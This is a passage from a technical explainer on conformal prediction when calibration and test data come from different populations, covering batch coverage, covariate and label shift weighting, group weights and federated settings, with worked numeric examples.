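Here the threshold comes from all the populations, while the centre and scale come from the test population's own cases. If half of the populations are like A and half are like B, and M is large, the 90% threshold is close to 1.64 standard deviations. This gives an interval of ±1.64 in A and ±4.93 in B, with 90% coverage in each, so one common threshold can replace separate calibration.

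Fewer known cases from the test population can also be enough. An extreme candidate value inflates its own population's standard deviation, so its score levels off near √M, which is 2.2 for M = 5 (four known cases plus the candidate). With normal data and many populations, the 90% threshold is below 2.2, so four known cases are enough for a finite interval.

In this version, the test population must have one fewer known case than each of the others, so a user with four cases from a new hospital has to pick five at random from each of the other hospitals and discard the rest. Dobriban and Yu also give an extension to random sizes. Coverage is again an average over the draw of the populations, and the estimated standard deviations are noisy in small populations, so coverage can differ from one population to another. In their simulations with this kind of data, the method compared favourably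 with standard conformal prediction and the methods of Dunn and colleagues.

### A threshold for a whole batch

All the methods so far in this section predict one case. A hospital that plans to use the intervals for its next thousand patients may want to know how many of the thousand they will cover. This is the purpose of (α, δ)-coverage, under which the intervals cover at least a share 1 − α of the new population's cases with probability at least 1 − δ. The split method of Duchi and colleagues achieves it by taking a quantile of quantiles:

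1. Fit a model on some of the populations, and set the rest aside for calibration.
2. In each calibration population, sort the n_i errors and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n_i + 1)⌉-th smallest. This number, S_i, is an error that the population seldom exceeds.
3. Sort these numbers across the m calibration populations and take the ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

Suppose the 90% errors in nine calibration hospitals are 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 21 and 34 mmHg. For δ = 0.1 the rank is 9, so every patient in the new hospital gets an interval of ±34 mmHg. For δ = 0.2 the rank is 8 and the interval is ±21 mmHg.

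The guarantee follows from applying the rank argument for a single population to the S_i, which are exchangeable because each is computed from its population by the same rule. The new population's S is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is, the intervals cover at least ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ of the new population's n cases, because those cases have errors no larger than the threshold.

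This argument never reorders the cases inside a population, so they may depend on each other in any way. In the study of sleep-deprived drivers, for example, (α, δ)-coverage holds even though the nine nights are ordered, as long as the drivers are exchangeable. But the guarantee doesn't control which readings the intervals miss. For α = 0.2 it permits one miss in nine readings, and that miss could always be on the ninth night.

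The exchangeability assumption also covers batch size. If the calibration hospitals have a thousand patients each and the new batch has only ten, the share of covered patients will vary more than in the calibration data, and it may fall below 1 − α with probability greater than δ. Taking ten random patients from each calibration hospital would restore exchangeability but make the S_i noisier.

### The jackknife version

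The split method needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration populations for a finite threshold. If there are five populations and two are used for calibration, δ can be no lower than 1/3. Using three lowers this limit to 1/4. For such cases, Duchi and colleagues adapt the jackknife-minmax, a relative of the jackknife+. For each population i, it fits a model to the other populations and computes S_i from that model's errors on population i. All m populations thus contribute to the threshold, and with five of them δ can be as low as 1/6. The interval runs from the lowest of the m models' predictions minus the threshold to the highest plus the threshold.

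Using the lowest and highest predictions makes the intervals longer, but the proof relies on it. If an interval misses a case, the error on that case exceeds the threshold under every one of the m models. If the intervals miss too many cases in the new population, the 1 − α quantile of the errors there exceeds the threshold under every model, and so does the smallest of these quantiles. Suppose the analyst also had the new population's answers and ranked all m + 1 populations by their smallest quantile over the available models. A failure would put the new population among the top share δ, and by exchangeability the probability of this is at most δ.

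Duchi and colleagues also tried a less cautious rule that takes quantiles of the m predictions plus or minus the S_i, as the jackknife+ does. In their experiment, this rule gave shorter intervals but reached the required coverage only when δ was small.

### Dopamine electrodes and camera traps

One of their data sets comes from electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Researchers exposed 15 electrodes to known concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages, with about 20,000 observations per electrode. Each electrode is a population because the electrodes differ in construction and experimental conditions. Each of 100 repetitions used five random electrodes for fitting a ridge regression and for calibration, and the other ten for testing.

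Both methods reached the target coverage, and the jackknife version gave shorter intervals than the split version. Duchi and colleagues used δ = 0.33 when they varied α, because for smaller δ the split method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000 for every α, as one would expect with so few calibration electrodes. At δ = 0.33 the guarantee is weak, since it may fail for one new electrode in three, but the data cannot support a much stronger one.

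The other data set consists of wildlife photographs from camera traps, and the task is to identify the species. Traps differ in lighting, background and the animals that pass by. After cleaning, there were 219 traps, 57 species and an average of 874 images per trap. The model was a neural network, and each of 20 repetitions used 50 traps for fitting and calibration and 169 for testing. Both methods again reached the target, but the split version gave smaller sets, though the difference was small at δ = 0.33. With 50 populations, setting some aside does little harm, while taking the union of the sets from 50 models adds species to the final set.

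Duchi and colleagues then compared the split version with ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction. For each α, they chose the largest δ at which the split version covered a larger share of all the test cases than the hierarchical method did. The split version's sets were then only slightly larger. The jackknife version gave the same result against the hierarchical jackknife+. The batch guarantee, which sounds stronger, therefore did not require much larger sets at these values of δ, but a user could not have found those values without the test answers.

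### Resizing with a few labelled cases

In the example of the nine hospitals, one unusual hospital with a 90% error of 34 sets the width for every patient in a new hospital, even if the new hospital is an ordinary one. The cure that Duchi and colleagues propose is to measure each hospital's errors relative to its own scale, using a small labelled sample from the new one:

1. Take L labelled cases at random from the new population, and the same number from each calibration population.
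2. In each population, compute a resizing factor, the 95% quantile of the errors on these L cases.
3. In each calibration population, divide the errors on the remaining cases by the factor, and take the 1 − α quantile of the ratios.
4. Take the 1 − δ quantile of these numbers across the populations, and multiply it by the new population's factor.

Suppose the unusual hospital has a factor of 30, so its 90% error of 34 becomes a ratio of 1.13, and the ratios of all nine hospitals lie between 0.8 and 1.2. For δ = 0.1, the threshold is then 1.2. A new hospital with a factor of 15 gets an interval of ±18, and one with a factor of 30 gets ±36. Without resizing, both get ±34.

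The guarantee holds for the cases outside the labelled sample. The calculation is the same for every population and uses the same number L of cases, so the ratios are exchangeable. Using equal numbers from every population also avoids the earlier problem that required a donated size.

Duchi and colleagues used 30 labelled cases per electrode in the dopamine data, with δ = 0.33, and 20 images per trap in the wildlife data, with δ = 0.05. In both, resizing made the sets smaller on average and kept the required coverage. For the electrodes, the reduction was clear at moderate values of 1 − α and small when 1 − α was close to 1. Resizing should help in the wildlife setting. If half of the 50 traps served for calibration, δ = 0.05 makes the threshold the largest of 25 numbers, so without resizing the worst trap determines the size of every set.

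At these sample sizes the resizing factor is a crude measure. With 20 or 30 cases, the 95% quantile with the usual correction is the largest error in the sample, and with fewer than 19 it is infinite. A user with ten labelled cases would have to choose a lower quantile, such as 80%. This choice affects the size of the sets but not the guarantee, provided the user makes it without looking at the calibration populations.

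How the labelled cases are chosen matters more. If they are the new hospital's first 20 patients, but a random 20 from each of the other hospitals, the new hospital's factor is not calculated in the same way as the others. Early patients may be easier to predict than later ones, for instance because doctors start with routine cases. If so, the new hospital's factor is too small and coverage falls. Taking the first 20 patients at every hospital restores the symmetry between hospitals, because (α, δ)-coverage doesn't require the cases within a population to be exchangeable.

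## Reweighting cases when the difference between populations is known

Some users have no labelled cases from the test population and no reason to treat it as a random draw, but they know how its features differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose a clinic wants to use its blood-pressure model at a day centre with older patients. Nobody has measured the blood pressure of the centre's patients, but its register lists their ages. If patients of the same age are otherwise similar in both places, the clinic can give its older calibration patients more weight and its younger ones less.

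Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The calibration cases are independent draws from a distribution P_X × P_{Y|X}, and the new case comes from Q_X × P_{Y|X}. The features have different distributions, P_X and Q_X, but the answer depends on them in the same way in both populations. The likelihood ratio

w(x) = Q_X(x) / P_X(x)

says how much more common the features x are in the test population. If two thirds of the clinic's patients but only 40% of the centre's are under 65, the ratio is 0.4/(2/3) = 0.6 for patients under 65 and 0.6/(1/3) = 1.8 for the others.

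### The weighted threshold by hand

Tibshirani and colleagues turn this ratio into a prediction set:

1. Fit the model and score the calibration cases as usual.
2. Give each calibration score the weight w(Xᵢ), the likelihood ratio at that case's features.
3. Add a score of infinity, with the weight w(x) of the new case's own features.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, and take as the threshold the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α.

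Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the clinic can use 1 and 3 instead of 0.6 and 1.8. The table shows the calculation for six calibration patients.

| Error (mmHg) | Age group | Weight | Cumulative share, new patient under 65 | Cumulative share, new patient 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 65 | 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | under 65 | 1 | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | under 65 | 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 9 | 65 or over | 3 | 55% | 46% |
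| 11 | under 65 | 1 | 64% | 54% |
| 16 | 65 or over | 3 | 91% | 77% |
| infinity | the new patient | 1 or 3 | 100% | 100% |

For 70% coverage, the weighted threshold is 16 for any new patient, while the ordinary rule uses the fifth smallest error, 11. The weighted threshold is higher because the older patients have larger errors and now get more weight.

For 80% coverage, the interval for a new patient under 65 is still ±16, but the interval for an older patient is the whole number line, because the six finite scores have only 77% of the weight. In general, the interval is infinite when the new case's weight is more than α/(1 − α) times the total weight of the calibration cases. For a 90% target, this threshold is one ninth of the total calibration weight.

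### The proof with unequal chances

The guarantee follows from a weaker symmetry than exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues call cases Z₁, …, Zₙ weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ) = w₁(z₁) · … · wₙ(zₙ) · g(z₁, …, zₙ),

where reordering the cases does not change g. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Independent cases from different distributions always qualify, as long as no distribution gives probability to values that are impossible under the first. Dependent cases can qualify too, because g may contain any dependence that ignores order. Under covariate shift, the weight function is 1 for each calibration case and w(x) for the new one.

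An example with two patients shows how the weights arise. Suppose one patient comes from the clinic and one from the centre, their ages are 50 and 75, and we don't know which is which. If the older patient is the centre's, the density of the data is P_X(50) · Q_X(75), times the densities of the two blood pressures given the ages. If the younger patient is the centre's, it is P_X(75) · Q_X(50), times the same two densities. The blood-pressure densities cancel in the ratio, so the odds that the older patient is the new one, from the centre, are w(75) to w(50), or three to one, which is a probability of 3/4. Without the covariate shift assumption, the blood-pressure densities could differ between the two cases, and the ages alone would not determine the odds.

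With n calibration cases the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the n + 1 cases are known, but not which of them is the new one.
2. The chance that the new case is zᵢ is the total density of the orderings that put zᵢ last, divided by the total density of all orderings.
3. If the cases are exchangeable, all orderings have the same density, so the chance is n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).
4. Under covariate shift, an ordering that puts zᵢ last has density w(xᵢ) · g. The factor g cancels, and the chance is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights.
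5. The new score is therefore a draw from the n + 1 scores with these chances. By the definition of a quantile, it is at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every collection of cases, so it holds on average.
6. The user does not know the new score and puts infinity in its place. As with equal weights, this does not change whether the new score lies above the quantile.

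Ordinary conformal prediction also has an upper limit on coverage, because the cumulative share rises by only 1/(n + 1) at each score. With weights, a single heavily weighted case can raise that share by much more, so Tibshirani and colleagues give no upper limit. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) proves that if the weights are bounded and no scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most a constant divided by n.

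### Airfoil noise

The main experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues uses 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils (wing sections), with five features such as the sound's frequency and the angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter (about 375 cases), and tested on the remaining half. To create a shift, they drew a second test set from that half, weighting each case by the exponential of a linear function of two features, so that the sample favoured low frequencies and a thick layer of slowed air on the wing's upper side. The target coverage was 90%.

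| Test cases | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| shifted | none | 82.2% |
| shifted | true weights | 90.8% |
| shifted | estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| shifted | estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The methods in the last two rows need the features of the test cases but not their answers. A classifier trained to tell calibration cases from test cases gives each case a probability p(x) of being a test case. The odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) are proportional to the likelihood ratio, so they can serve as weights. The random forest gave 2% of the cases a probability of 1, which would make their weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression in some splits.

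The experiment's conditions favour weighting. The researchers selected test cases using only the features, so the answers depend on the features in the same way in both populations by construction. Logistic regression assumes the kind of shift they created, and there were only five features. The results do show that weighting does little harm when there is no shift. Logistic weights then gave nearly the same coverage and interval length as no weights, and random-forest weights made both slightly more variable.

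### Effective sample size

Average coverage recovered, but it varied more from split to split than ordinary conformal prediction does without a shift. The usual explanation is that a few heavy cases now do most of the work of setting the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n̂ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The six patients above have weights that sum to 10 and squared weights that sum to 22, so they count as about 4.5 patients (10²/22). Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted test cases with n̂ of the calibration cases. The spread in coverage was almost the same as when they used all the calibration cases with the true weights on shifted test cases.

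This agreement does not hold in general. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the exact variance for large samples. Scale the weights to average 1 over the calibration population, and let K² be the average of their squares. With m calibration cases, the variance of coverage between calibration samples is about

[α²K² + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w(X) · 1{S > q}]] / m,

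where E_Q is an average over the test population, S is the score and q is the correct threshold. The second term grows with the weights of the test cases that the prediction set misses. If weights and scores are unrelated, the formula reduces to α(1 − α)K²/m, as if there were m/K² cases, in line with the effective sample size. If the heavy cases have the large scores, the variance is higher.

Pournaderi compares three shifts that all have K² = 16/7, so 500 calibration cases are equivalent to about 219 in each. For a 90% target, the formula gives a standard deviation of coverage of 2.2 percentage points when the heavily weighted cases have large scores, 2.0 when weights and scores are unrelated, and 1.5 when the heavily weighted cases have small scores. Without a shift, it would be 1.3.

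K² is infinite for some shifts, such as when a normally distributed feature has at least twice the variance in the test population. The guarantee on average coverage still holds, but more data help less than usual. If the variance is three times as large, Pournaderi's theory implies that a hundred times as many cases reduce the typical error in coverage by a factor of about 4.6 instead of the usual 10, as long as the scores behave regularly where the weights are extreme.

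Large weights do less harm when few test cases have them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the test population, so its weight is about 21. A bound based on the largest weight would treat 10,000 calibration cases as fewer than 500. For a 95% target, Pournaderi's bound instead uses the average weight among the 5% of test cases with the largest weights. That average is 5.2, so the 10,000 cases count as about 1,900.

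The user could also ignore this subgroup and use ordinary conformal prediction, which would lose at most one percentage point of coverage because the probability of any event differs by at most that much between the two populations. Weighting removes that loss, but in the worst case it more than doubles the standard deviation of coverage. Clipping, which lowers every weight above a limit to that limit, is a compromise between ordinary and weighted conformal prediction. Pournaderi shows how to choose the limit before seeing any answers, and how to raise the target so that the coverage from a particular calibration sample is high enough with a stated probability. If the weights go up to 4 and the user wants 95% coverage with 95% confidence, his bound based on the largest weight needs at least 1,100 calibration cases to give a finite interval.

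### When the answer depends on the features differently

Weighting cases by their features cannot correct a change in how the answer depends on those features. In the earlier example, errors are typically three times as large in population B as in population A. If both populations have the same mix of ages, body weights and medical histories, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the weighted method is the ordinary one, and a 90% threshold from A covers 42% of cases in B.

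An unrecorded feature can have the same effect. If more of the centre's patients take drugs for high blood pressure and neither register records this, patients with the same recorded features will have different blood pressures in the two places. Recording drug use would turn the problem back into covariate shift.

Pournaderi proposes a test for users who have a few labelled cases from the test population. If the answers depend on the features in the same way in both populations and the weights are right, the weighted distribution of the calibration scores and the unweighted distribution of the new scores estimate the same distribution. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A large gap refutes at least one of the two premises, but the test can't identify which, and a small gap doesn't prove either of them, partly because some differences between populations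 don't change the distribution of the scores. For example, if the model predicts 10 mmHg too high in one population and 10 mmHg too low in the other, the absolute errors can have the same distribution.

The number of labelled test cases limits what the test can detect. The largest gap between A and B is 48 percentage points, and with a very large calibration sample, the test would almost always detect it from 30 labelled cases from B. If the largest gap is only 5 points, which could still lower coverage from 90% to 85%, the test needs more than 700 labelled cases. But a user with 30 labelled cases can also calibrate on them directly, without assuming anything about the shift. So the test is least informative for users with hardly any labelled cases, who depend most on the weights.

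### Features that the calibration data do not reach

Suppose the clinic has never treated anybody over 90, and the centre has several such patients. The likelihood ratio for them is infinite. Lei and Candès point out that the method then puts all the weight on the infinite score and returns the whole number line, which always contains the answer. Coverage therefore holds even when there is no overlap at all, but the intervals for these patients are useless.

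This protection only works if the weights reflect the gap in the calibration data. A classifier used to estimate the weights may still give a moderate probability, and so a finite weight, to a new case unlike any in the calibration data. The interval will then look normal although nothing in the data supports it.

Partial overlap causes a similar but milder problem. If the weights average 1, a 90% interval for a new case of weight 21 is finite only if there are at least about 189 calibration cases.

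### When the weights are wrong

In a randomised trial the investigators know the weights because they set the treatment probabilities. Suppose they give a drug to older patients with probability 25% and to younger ones with probability 50%, and want to predict how any patient in the trial would do on the drug. Only treated patients can serve as calibration data, so older patients are under-represented. Lei and Candès show that the right weight is one divided by the probability of treatment, here 4 for older patients and 2 for younger ones. The prediction intervals then have guaranteed coverage in samples of any size, even if the outcome model is bad.

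In most other applications the user has to estimate the weights. Let ŵ be the estimate and w the true ratio, both scaled to average 1 over the calibration population. Lei and Candès prove that, if ŵ does not depend on the calibration cases,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is over the calibration population. The proof is short. The weights ŵ would be exactly right for some other test population, whose features have the density ŵ(x) · P_X(x), and for that population coverage is at least 1 − α. The real test population differs from it in the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between them, which equals the last term of the bound.

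Suppose the clinic believes that half of the centre's patients are 65 or over, but the true share is 60%. It then uses weights of 0.75 and 1.5 instead of 0.6 and 1.8. The average error in the weights is (2/3) × 0.15 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.2. Guaranteed coverage falls by half of this, from 90% to 80%.

The actual loss is usually smaller. If younger patients have errors like those in A and older ones like those in B, the clinic's weights amount to calibrating on the half-and-half pool from the earlier example. With 60% older patients, coverage is then 88%. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, Pournaderi explains that the loss is smaller because only the part of the weight error that varies with the score affects coverage. In his experiments, this part could be a tenth or less of the total variation distance.

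The choice of score can protect against inaccurate weights. Lei and Candès estimate a lower and an upper quantile of the answer for each patient, and score a case by how far its answer lies outside this range. If the quantiles are accurate, the range covers 90% of the answers at every feature value, so the correct threshold is close to zero whatever the weights are. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, coverage approaches or exceeds the target as the data grow if either the weights or the quantiles become accurate.

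They also simulated eight kinds of trial with 1,000 patients, of whom about 417 received the treatment, and estimated the weights from the data. In all eight, the coverage of their intervals was almost exactly the 95% target. A Bayesian tree model had the right coverage when the noise was the same for all patients, but covered too few cases when the noise varied. When the noise was the same for all patients, weighted conformal intervals built on that model were almost as short as intervals from the true quantiles.

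Weights are easiest to estimate when they depend on few features. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants predictions for its patients but will not share the sex of each one. If only the distribution of sex differs between the calibration data and this hospital, the share of women in each is enough to compute the weights. With 50% women in the calibration data and 80% at the new hospital, women get a weight of 1.6 and men 0.4, which gives the right average even if there are thousands of other features. The same theorem covers weights that depend only on which known population a case came from, or that are larger for cases close to the new one.

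### Matching the two sets of features directly

Estimated ratios become unreliable when there are many features and little overlap. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) avoids estimating the ratio by using kernel mean matching, which chooses weights between 0 and a fixed limit so that the weighted calibration cases and the test cases have nearly the same averages for a large family of functions of the features. The paper bounds the error in coverage by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the remaining mismatch between the averages, the second is proportional to 1/√n̂, where n̂ is again the effective sample size, and the third measures how badly the family of functions approximates the distribution of the scores. The limit on the weights keeps the second term from becoming too large.

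A selective version handles poor overlap by also choosing which test cases to keep, subject to a minimum share, and declining to predict for the rest. Laghuvarapu and colleagues argue that this suits drug discovery, where a chemist can set aside a molecule unlike any tested before.

They compared the methods on five sets of molecules, with tasks such as predicting toxicity or activity against HIV. For each set, they tested on the 15% of molecules farthest from its centre. The figures below are the average distance between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90% and five training runs.

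| Method | AMES (mutations) | Tox21 (toxicity) | BBB (entry to the brain) | hERG (heart toxicity) | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 16.6 | 40.9 | 42.4 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Classifier weights | 10.2 | 7.3 | 39.6 | 2.0 | 29.7 |
| Density estimates in 8 dimensions | 9.3 | 10.3 | 32.9 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Kernel mean matching | 7.8 | 5.3 | 31.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Selective version | 6.5 | 1.5 | 21.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

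Classifier weights based on 64 features made the HIV predictions worse than using no weights, which shows that weighting can do harm with that many features. Averaged over the five data sets, kernel mean matching with selection reduced the error by 55% compared with density estimates, while kernel mean matching without selection reduced it by only 19%. But the selective version kept only about half of the test molecules, the ones most like the calibration data, so most of its improvement came from declining to predict for the difficult molecules.

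Even the selective version missed its target by 21 points on average in the brain data. One reason may be that the researchers selected the test molecules by their chemical structure, whereas the weights used a neural network's summary of each molecule. The relationship between that summary and the answer may differ in unusual molecules.

### When the mix of answers changes

In some problems the features depend on the answer, as when a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. This is an example of label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change but the distribution of features for each answer does not. It is not covariate shift, because a patient with a cough is now more likely to have the disease than before.

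Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt the weighted method in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021). A case with answer y now has weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the share of y in the test population divided by its share in the calibration population. The new case's answer is unknown, so its weight is too. The method therefore tries each possible answer y, gives the placeholder the weight w(y), and includes y if its score is at or below the resulting threshold. An answer that has become more common gets a larger placeholder weight, so its threshold is at least as high as that of an answer that has become less common. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α, by the same proof as for covariate shift.

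In a simulation with three classes, the class shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, so the weights were 3, 1/3 and 5/3. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction typically fell short of its target coverage, while the weighted method met it with either true or estimated weights. On wine quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones, which Podkopaev and Ramdas attribute to imperfections in the classifier and the weights.

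Estimating the weights requires no answers from the test population. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and flags 55% of the new patients. If s is the share of new patients who are sick, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55, so s = 0.5. With K possible answers there are only K weights to estimate, whereas under covariate shift the weight is a function of all the features. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

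Calibrating separately for each class, as in the spam example earlier, avoids the need for weights because label shift does not change how the scores are distributed within a class. The guarantee holds in samples of any size and for any new mix of classes. The prediction sets tend to be larger, especially when the classes overlap or have few calibration cases. Separate calibration is the safer choice when there are only a few classes and all are common, but weights may be the only option when there are hundreds of classes and many are rare.

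### Any known joint distribution

Step 2 of the weighted proof only compares the densities of different orderings, so it does not use covariate shift or any other assumption about the joint density f. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) conclude that a conformal set with coverage of at least 1 − α exists for any joint distribution that has a density, however the cases depend on each other.

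Two things make it hard to compute. The number of orderings is (n + 1)!, which is 3.6 million for nine calibration cases and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. The user also has to know f, and someone who knew f completely could derive the distribution of the new answer directly, without conformal prediction. Assuming exchangeability or covariate shift helps because most of f then cancels.

Prinster and colleagues apply reweighting where the unknown part of the weights cancels and the rest is known. Suppose a program designs proteins, measures each one, and uses the result to choose the next. Each choice depends on all the earlier results, so the cases are neither independent nor exchangeable. But the program's rule gives the probability of every choice, and the unknown relationship between a protein's sequence and its properties does not change, so it cancels. The exact weights are still slow to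 compute. With 32 initial cases and ten later ones, all kept for calibration, the calculation has on the order of 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Using only the choices at the last three steps reduces this to about 69,000, but makes the weights approximate.

In tests with fluorescent proteins and 32 initial calibration cases, this approximation kept coverage at or above the target for ten rounds of design, while ordinary conformal prediction and a method that corrects only for the latest choice fell below it. The intervals were occasionally infinite because the program sometimes chose proteins very unlike the earlier ones. Limiting how far its choices could differ from the existing data made the intervals finite while maintaining coverage.

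## Known populations mixed in new proportions

Sometimes all the populations are known in advance and only their proportions change. A network of hospitals may calibrate its model on equal numbers of patients from each hospital, even though one hospital treats most of the patients. A stratified survey divides a country into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate, often overrepresenting small groups. In both cases the calibration data contain every population, but in the wrong proportions.

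Hierarchical conformal prediction treats populations as random draws and needs at least nine of them for a finite 90% interval. If the populations are instead a fixed list, such as a set of hospitals, and a new case comes from each with a stated probability, two populations are enough, however different they are. The guarantee does not extend to a hospital outside the list. It also holds only on average over the mixture, so coverage may be below 90% at a hospital with a small share of the patients.

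### Weighting each population by its share of the test cases

Suppose the shares q_k of the populations in the test data are known. The method that Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) present in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* averages the populations' score distributions with these shares:

1. Fit the model and score the calibration cases as usual.
2. Give population k a total weight of q_k, and split it equally among its n_k calibration cases. If it has none, put its weight on a score of infinity.
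3. Take as the threshold the smallest score with at least 1 − α of the weight at or below it.

The user doesn't need to know which population the new case comes from, or how the calibration data came to have their proportions.

In the running example, errors follow N(0,1) in population A and N(0,9) in population B. Suppose there are 500 calibration cases from each, but 20% of the new cases will come from A and 80% from B. A case from A then has a weight of 0.2/500 = 0.0004 and a case from B a weight of 0.0016. With plenty of data, the threshold solves

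0.2 [2Φ(q) − 1] + 0.8 [2Φ(q/3) − 1] = 0.9,

which gives q ≈ 4.60. It covers practically every case from A and 87.5% of those from B, or 90% overall. The unweighted pool gives 3.85, which would cover only 84% of these new cases. If the shares were the other way round, the weighted threshold would be 2.37, and the unweighted one would make the intervals about 60% too long.

A change in the proportions of known populations is a special case of covariate shift in which the weights depend only on which population a case comes from. Within each population, the old and new cases must have the same distribution. The method differs from the weighted method in the previous section only by leaving out the placeholder for the new case, which makes the intervals slightly shorter and slightly reduces coverage.

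### The guarantee and the swap behind it

Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that, for any fixed numbers of calibration cases,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − max (q_k/n_k),

where the maximum is over the populations with at least one calibration case. In the example, it is 0.0016, so coverage is at least 89.84%. A user who insists on 90% can lower α by 0.0016 beforehand.

The proof uses exchangeability only inside each population:

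1. The new case comes from population k with probability q_k. Overall coverage is therefore the average, with weights q_k, of the chance that the set covers a new case from k.
2. A new case from k is exchangeable with the n_k calibration cases from k. The chance of covering it stays the same if it trades places with one of them, so that the old case becomes the one to predict and the new case helps to set the threshold.
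3. The trade replaces one score, which has a weight of q_k/n_k. The threshold after the trade is therefore no lower than the 1 − α − max(q_k/n_k) quantile of the original weighted scores.
4. Averaging over all possible trades, coverage is at least the weight of the calibration scores at or below that quantile. By the definition of a quantile, this is at least 1 − α − max(q_k/n_k).

If populations with no calibration cases make up more than a share α of the test cases, the interval is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that in this case any method with a distribution-free guarantee must have intervals of infinite expected length.

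The Lei and Candès bound for estimated weights is much weaker here. The true weight for population k is q_k/p_k, where p_k is the probability that a calibration case comes from k, and the group-weighted method in effect estimates p_k by n_k/n. With K equally common populations and n cases, the relative error of this estimate is about √(K/n), and the Lei and Candès bound subtracts an amount of that order from the target coverage. With many populations averaging ten cases each, it guarantees only about 77% coverage for a 90% target, and adding more populations of the same size does not improve the guarantee. If 100 populations have exactly ten cases each, the new bound subtracts 1/(100 × 10), or 0.1 percentage points.

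The general bound is pessimistic because it includes harmless errors. Suppose the calibration data happen to contain too many cases from A. The method then gives each of them less weight than the true ratio would, but the total weight of A is exactly q_A, whereas the true ratio would make it too large. The errors cancel only because the counts come from the calibration data themselves, and they would not if the user estimated the proportions from another sample.

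### One small population

The loss in guaranteed coverage depends on the size of the smallest population, which seems too cautious when all the others are large. Bhattacharyya and Barber tested this in a simulation with an 80% coverage target, between 5 and 50 equally weighted populations, and 2,000 trials per setting. The ranges of the populations' scores did not overlap. In one version, every population supplied 100 calibration cases, and in another, every population supplied one. In the third, one population supplied one case and the others supplied 100 each.

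The third version lost about as much coverage as the second. For a closely related design, Bhattacharyya and Barber derive an exact coverage loss of 1/(K(n_min + 1)), where K is the number of populations and n_min is the size of the smallest. With an 80% target and five populations, coverage is 70% if the smallest population has one case and 79.8% if it has 100. With 50 populations and one case in the smallest, coverage is 79%.

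They chose the small population so that its scores lay right at the threshold, so a single case decided where the threshold fell. If its scores had been far above or below, its size would hardly have mattered. They expect the loss in a typical problem to depend more on the average population size than on the smallest. Either way, the guarantee approaches the target as the number of populations grows, even if some of them supply only one case. Calibrating each population separately would give infinite intervals for such small populations.

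### Estimated shares and changes inside a population

If the population shares in the test data are unknown, the user can estimate them from m test cases with known populations but unknown answers. The coverage guarantee then falls by a further 1/(m + 1), which is one percentage point when m = 99. With this correction, hospital admission records would be enough to reweight a network's calibration data.

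A change inside a population is harder to correct. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) measures some outcomes only in certain years. In *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Lee, Jung and Hong (2026) aim to predict current cholesterol levels from earlier waves of the survey. Wieczorek's corrections for survey designs apply to a single point in time. NHANES gives people in the same demographic group roughly equal chances of selection and over-samples minorities. Group weights would correct for that design, but the people inside a group also change between waves, for instance as the population ages.

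The proposed weight therefore has two factors, one for the change in the group's share and one for the change in the distribution of continuous features within the group. In simulations, this method had coverage close to the target, while methods that weight only by group sometimes covered far too few or far too many cases. However, the second factor is again a likelihood ratio that must be estimated, and the guarantee includes a term for the estimation error. This term shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of continuous features, so the method loses part of the advantage of having only a few weights to estimate.

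### Partial exchangeability

Hospitals may also be unable to pool their data for legal or commercial reasons. In federated learning, several organisations train one model through a central server while each keeps its own records. *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends conformal prediction to this setting, where each organisation's cases form a population.

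Their assumption is a variant of partial exchangeability, an idea that goes back to de Finetti. Give each population k one imaginary extra score beyond its n_k calibration scores. Two conditions must hold:

- Reordering the n_k + 1 scores inside each population leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged.
- The new case's score is, with probability λ_k, the extra score of population k.

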